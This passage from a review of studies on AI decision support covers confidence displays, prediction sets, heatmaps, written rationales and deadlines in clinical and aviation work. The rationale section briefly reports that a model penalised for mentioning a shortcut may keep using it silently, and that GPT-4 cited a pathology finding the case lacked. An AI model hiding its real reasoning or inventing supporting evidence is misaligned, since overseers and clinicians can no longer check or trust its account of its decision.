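An earlier experiment with pilots had a better result. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect ice on the aircraft and advised them on how to respond. Half of the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, which was 70% according to *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012). The other half saw a graph of the system's confidence in the current case and the four before it.

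The pilots who saw the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely.

The two experiments probably had different results mainly because low-confidence advice was right at different rates. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the icing system was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence and 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Some of the pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice. Doing so works well when that advice is right 25% of the time, but badly when it is right 60% of the time.

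| | Vehicle task | Icing task, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence advice is right | 90% | 89% |
| Low-confidence advice is right | 60% | 25% |
| Correct decisions if the operator accepts everything | 75% | 70% |
| Correct decisions if the operator does the opposite of all low-confidence advice | 65% | 85% |

The icing column assumes two confidence levels and two possible responses. The real display also had a "variable" level, and Price notes that several combinations of controls could keep the aircraft safe. The size of the gain from rejecting low-confidence advice may therefore have been different, but rejecting it was clearly better than following it.

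If a developer knows that low-confidence advice is usually wrong, the system could do better than show a warning by withholding that advice, or by recommending the other action if there are only two. The confidence display therefore helped pilots with a problem that the developer could have partly removed. The display also had a drawback, because pilots who rejected all low-confidence advice rejected the quarter of it that was right.

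### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm has two states, such as "ok" and "too high". A graded alarm adds at least one in between, such as "potentially too high". This helps most when operators can't check every alarm. Suppose 20 of 100 alarms are real, and an operator has time to check 25. If all alarms look the same, the operator will find 5 of the real ones on average. If the system marks 25 as urgent, and 15 of those are real, the operator will find 15 by checking only the urgent ones.

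Wiczorek and Manzey found in experiments that people did better with graded alarms than with two-state alarms. Bartlett and McCarley found no such benefit in a task where people judged whether an image had more blue or more orange dots. An automated aid showed its certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1 (97.5%), and none of these formats improved how people used its advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues point out that people in the alarm studies had a second task to do at the same time. They suggest that people may depend more on confidence information when they have less time to verify the advice. Their own participants had only one task, which could also be part of why the labels helped them so little. The idea still needs a direct test, because the experiments differed in other ways too.

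### Colours

Colours are quick to read, but the designer has to choose the cutoffs between them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) shows how much these cutoffs can matter. The study's 104 participants played the role of customer service staff and matched each email to one of eight standard replies. An AI ranked the replies and gave each either a number between 0 and 1 or a traffic light.

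The AI's first choice was wrong for two of the ten emails, and the right reply was in second place both times.

| AI's first and second choices | As traffic lights | Right answers with numbers | Right answers with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

In the first case, the right reply had a red light, which probably discouraged some people from choosing it. In the second, two yellow lights showed that the choice was open, while the numbers may have led people to choose the reply with the slightly higher score. Markus and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but each pattern is based on a single email. They couldn't explain a difference on a third email. Workload didn't differ significantly between the groups.

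An obvious place for the border is the confidence level above which the operator should accept the advice without checking it. In the earlier example, this was 75% for an operator with no opinion. But operators who are right 80% of the time, independently of the AI, should accept advice they agree with when the AI's confidence is above 43%, and advice they disagree with only when it is above 92%. One border can't work for both cases, which is a good reason to also show the number to experienced operators who form their own view first.

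The colours also need a consistent meaning. In the customer service task, red meant a poor match. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, used red for the highest confidence because their system warned of enemy targets. An operator who moved between two such systems could easily read red as the opposite of what it meant.

Spain and Bliss showed 41 students a simulated radar image for one second, then a message saying how confident the system was that the image contained a target. The message showed 25%, 50% or 75% as a number on a coloured bar, and the figures were calibrated. When the system was more confident, participants raised false alarms on a larger share of the images without a target. Spain and Bliss consider this a drawback of showing confidence and compare it to automation bias. But a calculation from their results for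 low-quality images shows that the number of false alarms fell as the system's confidence rose.

| Stated confidence | Images without a target, out of 24 | False alarm rate | False alarms per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18 | 41% | 7.4 |
| 50% | 12 | 58% | 7.0 |
| 75% | 6 | 81% | 4.9 |

People should report more targets when targets are more likely, which means missing fewer of them but accepting some increase in the false alarm rate. The table can't show whether participants reported too many, because that depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

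### A traffic light for doctors

In a 2026 randomized trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations whenever they wanted. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

One group of doctors saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

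This is one of the more encouraging results for showing uncertainty to professionals, but the trial didn't test the parts of the display separately, so it's unclear which part helped. The benchmark accuracy describes the system in general, while the rating and the light concern a particular case. General information can change how people respond to the same case-specific figure. Spain and Bliss told some participants that their system was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. With low-quality images and a stated confidence of 50%, people reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images with the "advanced" system and 12.8 with the "obsolete" one.

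The trial's design may also have favoured the traffic-light display. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so anything that made doctors more sceptical was likely to help. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the same scepticism could lead them to reject more good advice than bad. The errors in the trial were planted, and other language models may detect planted errors more easily than real ones, since models often make the same mistakes as each other. A hospital would need to test the traffic-light display on errors that ChatGPT had made on its own.

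### Prediction sets

A prediction set gives the operator alternatives as well as a sign of uncertainty. The simplest version always lists the same number of answers, such as the three most likely. A conformal prediction set varies in length, so a single answer means the model's uncertainty is fairly low.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared lists of three answers with conformal lists in a randomized trial. The three tasks were to recognise objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identify emotions in online comments, and say what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. On each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 had lists of three and 50 had conformal lists. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage, and participants knew the coverage.

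| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Coverage of the conformal lists | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of the conformal lists | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Accuracy gain over lists of three, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

People were more accurate with conformal lists on all three tasks. For emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with lists of three. Another 50 people then did the same task with slightly longer conformal lists, averaging 2.77 emotions, and were right 56.9% of the time. People did best when the list had only one answer, and the longer version produced fewer such lists. A designer should therefore consider how often a method gives a single answer, as well as the average length of its lists.

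No group in the trial saw a single answer with a percentage, so the trial doesn't show that a list is better. A list might well be worse in some cases. The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time for emotions and 91.1% for names, and people given either kind of list did worse than that. The lists didn't show which answer the model rated most likely, so people couldn't just follow it. Ranking the answers would let them do so, but it might also make them less willing to consider the alternatives.

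Participants were members of the public with no deadline, and the lists didn't consistently make them faster. People tended to do worse with conformal lists than without help on objects that the model often failed to recognise, such as buckets and blankets. Cresswell and colleagues also warn that coverage may be lower than stated for cases that get long lists. Those are the difficult cases, where an operator most needs to know whether the right answer could be missing.

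### Showing where the uncertainty comes from

A designer could also show aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, because they can call for different actions. Suppose a model gives a diagnosis 60% confidence. If that is because the shadow on the X-ray could mean either of two diseases (aleatoric uncertainty), another person looking at the same image may not be able to tell which it is, so the doctor might order a different test. If it is because the model has seen few patients like this one (epistemic uncertainty), an experienced radiologist may recognise the disease at once.

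Showing the two kinds of uncertainty as separate percentages would be clumsy. Operators would have to learn what each one meant, combine them to judge the advice, and then decide what to do. The split can also be unreliable, because the networks in an ensemble can make the same mistake. None of the experiments above showed operators the two kinds separately.

It is probably better to name the cause of the uncertainty, for example "few past cases with this aircraft type" or "image partly blurred". Other experiments with uninhabited vehicles, by Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020), give some support for this. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants saw messages such as a warning that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was uncertain. Together with a transparent display, such messages could raise hit rates. But the fog may not affect which vehicle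 is better, so a message about it doesn't show how likely the recommendation is to be right and can only supplement a confidence figure.

### The cost to attention

Every format takes some attention away from other work. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, measured this with 34 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes through fog of varying density, while the driver did a visual search task on a tablet. One group also saw an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, with its rate shown as a number. The rate rose from 50 beats per minute in clear conditions to 140 in thick fog, and the screen flashed red for half a second when the rate increased. Near the end, the system failed and the driver had seven seconds to take over before a collision.

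Drivers with the heartbeat display took over more safely and adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed. They also reported a higher workload and did worse on the search task. That is probably a good trade for a driver. But an air traffic controller's other task may be watching a second pair of aircraft, and neglecting it could be as dangerous as accepting bad advice.

The heartbeat also showed how far the car's sensors could reach, not how likely the system was to fail. Drivers could see the fog for themselves, so the display may have worked mainly by drawing their attention back to the road. A simple alert might do that while giving them less to read.

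An uncertainty display doesn't always need constant attention. Kunze and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment by Helldin and colleagues that used seven bars to show uncertainty. Drivers who had the bars spent longer looking away from the road than drivers who didn't, but they took over faster when they had to. The bars may have let them relax when the system was reliable.

The icing experiment can't settle the question. Its pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, and Price reports that all of them missed it, with or without the confidence graph. The failure was so hard to notice that the experiment couldn't show whether the graph made pilots more likely to miss it.

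### What speaks for each format

None of these experiments compared all the formats on one task, so the evidence for choosing a format is indirect. The best choice depends mostly on what the operator has to decide.

| Format | What speaks for it | Main weakness | Where to try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Keeps small differences and lets operators weigh the advice against their own view | People may misread it or not respond to it | Experienced operators who form their own opinion first |
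| Frequency | People responded to it more in one small experiment, and it can show how many past cases there are | Takes longer to read and needs a clear definition of "such cases" | Decisions with a few minutes to spare, and training |
| Word or colour | Quick to read, and can mark the point where the operator should check | Hides differences within a category, and a badly placed border can mislead | One clear choice between accepting and checking |
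| Graded alarm | Helps operators decide which alarms to check first | Little reason to expect a benefit if operators can check everything | Monitoring alongside other work |
| Prediction set | Offers alternatives, and a single answer marks an easier case | Long lists may not help, and an unranked list hides the model's first choice | Diagnosis, when the operator can tell the listed answers apart |
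| Cause of the uncertainty | Can point to a useful next step | Doesn't say how likely the advice is to be right | Beside a confidence figure, if the operator can act on the cause |

Designers can combine formats, such as a colour that operators can read at a glance and a number for those who want more detail. They should also test the display against having no confidence figure at all. Price compared several ways of showing a system's confidence, including numbers, bars, colours, words and faces, in a task about choosing drug insurance. The type of display made no difference to people's trust, and neither trust nor performance was better than with no display. Comparing the displays only with each other would not have revealed this lack of improvement.

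## Deciding whether to add an explanation

A low confidence score signals that the operator should check the advice but doesn't help with the check, whereas an explanation might. If a tool marks the shadow on an X-ray that led it to suggest pneumonia, the doctor can start there instead of searching the whole image.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose whether to accept the AI's answer, check it or do the task alone by weighing the effort against the likely reward. In their account, accepting takes almost no effort, so an explanation reduces overreliance when checking the answer with it takes much less effort than doing the task unaided. It does little when the two take about the same effort.

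They think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit. In one, people answered questions about a written passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people judged the calories in food from a photo. The explanation listed the ingredients, but checking the AI's answer meant estimating the calories in each one and adding them up.

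In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when given an explanation, especially one that was easy to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right answer paid more.

Explanations suit mazes very well, because solving a large maze is slow but anyone can check whether a drawn route crosses a wall. Finding a hairline fracture is somewhat similar, because a radiologist may overlook it on the full image but recognise it quickly once a box marks the spot. A box helps less with telling pneumonia from heart failure. Both can cloud the same part of the lung, so a doctor who knows where to look still has most of the work to do.

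An explanation's value depends on what it reveals, as the cost rule for checking shows. In the earlier example, accepting wrong advice costs 20 and a full check costs 5. Half of the advice is 90% reliable and half is 60% reliable, so the operator does best to check only the 60% advice. An explanation added to this example costs 1 to read.

| | Average cost per decision | Decisions in which the operator accepts wrong advice |
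|---|---|---|
| No explanation, full check of the 60% advice | 3.5 | 5% |
| Explanation reveals every error, operator reads it every time | 1 | 0% |
| Explanation reveals 30% of errors, operator reads it every time | 4.5 | 17.5% |

The operator in the last row believes that the explanation reveals every error and has stopped making full checks. An operator who knew the explanation's limits would still fully check the 60% advice and be no worse off. An explanation can therefore do harm by replacing a better check, so the designer needs to know how often it would reveal a mistake.

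### How a heatmap is made

Grad-CAM is a common method of drawing heatmaps for networks that read images. The later layers of such a network produce a set of coarse maps, each showing how strongly some visual pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM combines these maps in four steps:

1. Choose the diagnosis to explain, such as pneumonia.
2. For each map, calculate how much the pneumonia score would change if the values on the map rose slightly. The average over all positions is the map's weight.
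3. At each position, multiply every map's value by its weight, add the results and replace negative totals with zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

Suppose two maps have weights of 0.6 and −0.4. At a spot where their values are 3 and 2, the weighted total is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, and the spot lights up on the heatmap. At a spot where their values are 1 and 4, the total is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which is set to zero. That second spot looks irrelevant on the heatmap, although it counted against pneumonia.

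The picture can also look more precise than it is. If the maps are 7 cells wide and the X-ray shows 35 centimetres of the body, each cell covers 5 centimetres, but the enlargement smooths the edges.

A heatmap is meant to show which parts of an X-ray influenced the network's result, but the doctor still has to guess what the network detected there. A bright patch over the lower lung could indicate pneumonia, fluid from heart failure or an image flaw that the network misclassified as disease. The heatmap can also mislead because it measures the effect of small changes to the image, not the effect of removing the whole patch. A developer can test this by covering the bright area and running the network again. If the pneumonia score barely drops, the area mattered less than the heatmap indicated. This test isn't conclusive, because an X-ray with a covered patch is an unusual input.

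### How a written rationale is made

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led to the system's answer. Written rationales often sound faithful but may not be. Each token a language model writes depends on the input and the tokens before it. If the model writes its reasons before its diagnosis, the reasons can affect the diagnosis, but so can information the model never mentions. If the diagnosis comes first, the reasons can't have affected it.

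For example, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked GPT-4 to diagnose a woman with a mass in one eye and explain its answer step by step. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread, then listed the findings that supported the diagnosis. But one step had the heading "Pathological Confirmation", although the case gave no laboratory result and said only that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis.

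Training can also make written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, it may learn to keep using the shortcut without mentioning it.

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if it points to facts that the operator can verify, such as masses in the liver, but what it omits can be dangerous. Suppose a model suggests heart failure mainly because the patient is old, but its rationale discusses only the X-ray. A doctor could confirm every statement in the rationale and never learn that the model relied mainly on age. The nurse-scheduling tool described earlier avoids this problem by taking its reason directly from its calculation, which is much harder to do with a large neural network.

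### Clinicians who saw heatmaps

In 2022 and early 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in a randomized trial of heatmaps. They read written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They handled two cases without AI, three with advice from a standard model, and three with advice from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

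Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far this changed.

| | Advice alone | Advice with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have had some protective effect. But even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without the AI. Heatmaps may be poorly suited to revealing systematic bias, because such bias is a pattern across many patients and each heatmap covers only one patient.

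Another experiment compared two types of explanation for advice on chest X-rays. The participants were 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight cases and then saw advice, which was correct for six of them. One group saw a box around the region the advice was based on. The other saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's X-ray.

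| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes led to better results when the advice was right, and the small difference when it was wrong could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also spent less time considering the advice and accepted it faster, whether it was right or wrong. They may have accepted more of it without checking.

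No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the results don't show whether the boxes helped or the example images distracted people. Three radiologists made the explanations by hand, so the results also don't show how well a real model's heatmaps would work.

The confidence figures in this experiment are also hard to interpret. The researchers chose them at random between 65% and 94%, so they were unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes only if the figure was low, and other physicians only if it was high. But high figures also came with tighter boxes and more typical examples, so we can't separate the effect of the figures from that of the explanations.

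AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammogram study at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan in which heatmaps had a much larger effect. Filippo Pesapane and his team had six breast radiologists read the same 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart. They first worked alone, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The AI rated how suspicious each examination looked, and the researchers moved 30% of its ratings by one category without telling the radiologists.

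| Altered cases in which the radiologist followed the AI | Advice alone | Advice with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Advice came before the radiologist's own reading | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Advice came after the radiologist's own reading | 33.9% | 17.2% |

The least experienced radiologists improved most. When the advice came first, they followed 41.7% of the altered ratings without heatmaps and 20.0% with them.

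The radiologists saw heatmaps only in the last round, after they had read every examination twice and worked with the AI for a full round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The size of the effect is also uncertain, partly because the study had only six radiologists. For advice shown first, the raw counts imply that heatmaps cut the odds of following an altered rating by about 62%, but the researchers' adjusted model gives 44%.

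Another problem is that the researchers created the errors by altering the model's ratings. If the heatmaps still showed what had led to the original ratings, they could have contradicted the altered ones. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap shows whatever led to the mistake, which may look quite convincing. The study shows that overreliance can be far lower when heatmaps are shown, but errors in a hospital's own system may be harder to catch.

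### Radiologists who saw written rationales

In the trial most favourable to written rationales, Spitzer and colleagues gave 20 published cases to 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists wrote the diagnosis in their own words. One group had no AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's advice as a brief answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis.

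| | Brief answer | List of five | Step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI's first diagnosis | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Share of wrong advice followed when its explanation was also wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The 12.2 points include the benefit of the advice itself, so the effect of adding a rationale is better measured against the brief answer. That difference was 7.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Some of it may reflect more accurate advice, because asking GPT-4 for a step-by-step answer made it right on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. A radiologist who simply copied the AI would therefore have gained 5 points.

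Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. First, they kept only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step rationales and 89.6% with brief answers, and the researchers found no significant effect. But those scores left little room for improvement, and the restriction excluded the cases where the formats differed. Second, they used a statistical model that included all the cases and adjusted for the correctness of the advice. In that analysis, the odds of a right diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with rationales as with brief answers. The rationales may well have helped, but probably by less than 7.2 points.

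The researchers attribute the gain to radiologists getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Their figures don't support this for the comparison with brief answers, because radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong advice with either format. The clearest difference was on correct diagnoses with faulty explanations. Radiologists accepted 94.0% of these when they came as step-by-step rationales and 81.2% when they came as brief answers. The rationales seem mainly to have made radiologists more likely to accept correct advice, even when the reasons given were wrong. The brief answers averaged 63 words, against 189 for the step-by-step rationales, but some also cited findings that supported the diagnosis.

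The list of five did badly because radiologists often chose its first diagnosis when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking about what might be missing. The prediction sets that helped people in the earlier trial were usually shorter and didn't rank the answers.

A study from Seoul National University Hospital directly assessed the quality of the rationales. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, 10 readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from OpenAI's models. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o, working from the images themselves, was right 27%.

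Better rationales made readers less likely to reject right advice (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong advice (odds ratio 1.71). Suppose that, with weak rationales, readers would reject 30% of right advice and accept 30% of wrong advice. With better rationales, they would reject about 25% of right advice and accept about 42% of wrong advice. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, better rationales would help overall only when the AI is right more than about 72% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy would be just above that threshold and GPT-4o's far below it.

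For one patient with a chest wall mass, the AI wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer. Its rationale, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality, described a well-defined nodule that showed up strongly on a contrast scan. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Such a description can be accurate and still fit more than one tumour, so checking it against the scan may not reveal the mistake.

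The case also suggests caution about the odds ratios, because the researchers didn't assign good and bad rationales at random. A wrong diagnosis that resembles the right one is easier to argue for and harder to reject, so some of the apparent effect of good writing may come from that resemblance.

### Pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines 33 studies of classification tasks, in which people choose among set answers. The results are standardised differences, which are differences in accuracy divided by how much people's accuracy varies.

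| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is a gain of 0.9 points. Most of the benefit over working without AI therefore comes from the advice. A trial that compares explained advice with no advice, but not with unexplained advice, will greatly overstate the benefit of the explanation.

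Even the pooled gain of 0.09 may be too high, because studies at higher risk of bias found larger gains. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from features such as how it assigned people to groups and whether it might have reported results selectively. The gain over advice alone was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled gain was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant.

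The type of explanation made no clear difference. The estimate was 0.11 for feature attribution (which includes heatmaps), 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag suggests that the fit between explanation and task matters more, which agrees with the account based on the effort of checking. A counterfactual might help a planner who is exploring options but burden someone choosing quickly between two diagnoses.

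A small average gain in accuracy doesn't show that people are catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 10% more of the AI's answers, regardless of whether they are right. Accuracy then changes by

0.10 × (the AI's accuracy − people's own accuracy).

If the AI is right 80% of the time and people alone are right 65% of the time, accuracy rises by 1.5 points, although overreliance rises too. If the two accuracies are reversed, accuracy falls by 1.5 points. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that when researchers chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, explanations didn't improve accuracy over advice alone and seemed to increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so almost anything that made radiologists follow it more often would have looked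 like a success.

### Who can use the explanation

Experts can check an explanation more easily than non-experts. A radiologist can often see at once whether a marked area of an X-ray really shows pneumonia, whereas a doctor who rarely reads X-rays may have to trust the marking. But the radiologist is also less likely to need it. An explanation should therefore help most when people can recognise the right answer but might not have found it themselves.

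Experiments with chest X-rays partly fit this. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study led by Susanne Gaube in which annotated advice significantly improved the readings of internal and emergency medicine doctors but only slightly improved those of radiologists. In the Seoul study, readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong advice (odds ratio 0.54).

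Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system before the errors began. A good record over a few months could have the same effect on experienced staff in a hospital or control room.

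### Explanations with outcome feedback

Operators may also need practice to learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong recommendations. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time when its heatmap highlights one compact area, but only 40% when the highlighting is scattered. This pattern would be very useful, but operators can't discover it if they never find out the right answers. Even with feedback, learning it could take a while. If one heatmap in six is scattered, an operator would see only about five scattered heatmaps in 30 cases.

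In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 74 studies and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Explanations didn't account for the differences between studies. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the same studies to see whether outcome feedback mattered. The typical study had a single session of 30 tasks, with no practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 gave any participants feedback on the right answers.

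| | Estimated difference (g) | 95% credible interval | Results included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

Here g is the standardised difference between how well the person and AI did together and how well the better of the two did alone. It can be negative, as in the estimate of −0.31, even when explanations help. For example, if an AI is right 85% of the time alone and 80% with a person in charge, g is negative even if the explanation raised the joint result from 78%. Haag's comparison with unexplained advice is the better guide to what an explanation adds.

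Among studies that gave explanations, those that also gave feedback had results 0.60 higher, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This would fit with explanations giving people a cue and people learning from feedback how to read it.

However, none of the studies varied feedback itself, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the factors that Vaccaro's team had considered, and the effects kept the same direction each time. That is reassuring, but 24 results from a handful of studies are too few to be conclusive, and the effect of explanations with feedback could still be zero or negative.

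If the effect is real, it is very important for operations where staff learn the right answer late or never. A hospital could still provide feedback in training by having staff work through old cases with the AI's advice and explanations, then showing them the confirmed diagnoses. The training cases should include enough of the system's mistakes for staff to see what its explanations look like when it is wrong.

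### Looking at the explanations of known errors

Before building an explanation into a display, a designer can test whether it helps people spot the system's mistakes. The best test cases are mistakes the system has already made, since planted errors may be easier or harder to spot. The designer generates an explanation for each mistake and checks whether it helps an experienced reviewer spot the mistake. Hindsight makes faults look obvious, so the reviewer should see these cases mixed with correct recommendations, without being told which are wrong.

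If the reviewer spots 15 of 50 mistakes, we can estimate that they would spot about 30% of mistakes with the explanations, give or take 13 percentage points. If they also reject 30% of the correct recommendations, the explanations haven't helped them tell right from wrong. The reviewer should also judge a similar set of cases without explanations, because an expert may catch many of the mistakes from the X-ray alone.

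Timing both sets shows whether the explanation makes the check faster. An explanation that takes a minute to assess is little use if the reviewer can read the X-ray in the same time. The designer might then try one that is quicker to verify, such as a line drawn across the heart with its measured width instead of a paragraph about an enlarged heart.

Haag notes that organisations often want explanations for transparency and accountability, regardless of their effect on accuracy. If an explanation does little to reveal mistakes, the designer may be able to meet that need by recording it for later review and letting operators open it on request. This leaves room on the main display for information that operators can use in the decision.

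## Fitting the support to the time available

An explanation available on request helps only if the operator has time to read it. Suppose a controller needs 10 seconds to check an advised turn on the radar and 8 seconds to read the tool's reasons. With 25 seconds to decide, the controller can do both, but with 12 seconds there is time for only one. With 6 seconds, the controller can do neither and must either follow the advice or act on a plan already in mind.

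Operators facing a deadline are also more drawn to the recommendation, because it is the one item on the screen they can use without further thought. Psychologists describe a similar effect, anchoring, in which people adjust away from the first figure they see and stop adjusting sooner when they are short of time.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this pull with 28 pathology experts. The experts looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. They did this alone and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen, working under a time limit on half of the images. The researchers treated each final estimate as roughly a weighted average:

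final estimate = (1 − w) × expert's own earlier estimate + w × AI's estimate.

The AI's estimate got almost as much weight as the expert's own, and its weight rose under the time limit.

In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, a wrong figure from the AI moved an expert from the right side of a 25% cutoff, the minimum for one kind of DNA test, to the wrong side. The time limit didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. For example, suppose the true share and the expert's own estimate are both 30%, and the AI shows 10%. If the expert gives the AI's figure a weight of w = 0.4, the final estimate is 22%, and with w = 0.6 it is 18%. Each counts as one error, but 18% is further off. This comparison rests on only about 39 cases (7% of 560 estimates). The AI also improved the experts' accuracy overall, and made up for some of the accuracy they had lost under the time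 limit when they worked alone.

Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier studies that disagree about whether people rely on automation more or less when time is short. One possible reason is that people short of time stick with whichever answer they already have. That answer is the advice if it was on the screen from the start, but it may be their own if they have just committed to one.

### Deadlines, workload and stakes

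A short deadline often comes with a heavy workload and high stakes, but these are different problems. A controller may have five minutes to settle a conflict while handling 15 other aircraft, or 30 seconds and nothing else to do. In the threshold rule for checking advice, higher stakes raise the loss from a wrong decision, which on its own is a reason to check more. A heavier workload means that a check takes up more of the time needed for other tasks, and a deadline limits what a check can find or leaves no time for one.

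In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong advice more often. The finding about wrong advice was only a trend, but it suggests that people who spend longer looking at an AI's answer aren't necessarily checking it.

Heavy workload and short deadlines also have different remedies. A designer can ease workload by taking other tasks away, or by using graded alarms to show what needs attention first. When the deadline is the problem, the designer can give the advice sooner or leave less to read.

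An assistant called CODA, which Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, is mainly a remedy for workload. It estimates the traffic, the pending tasks and the controller's readiness, both now and a short time ahead, and then chooses one of three modes:

- **Manual:** it monitors and informs;
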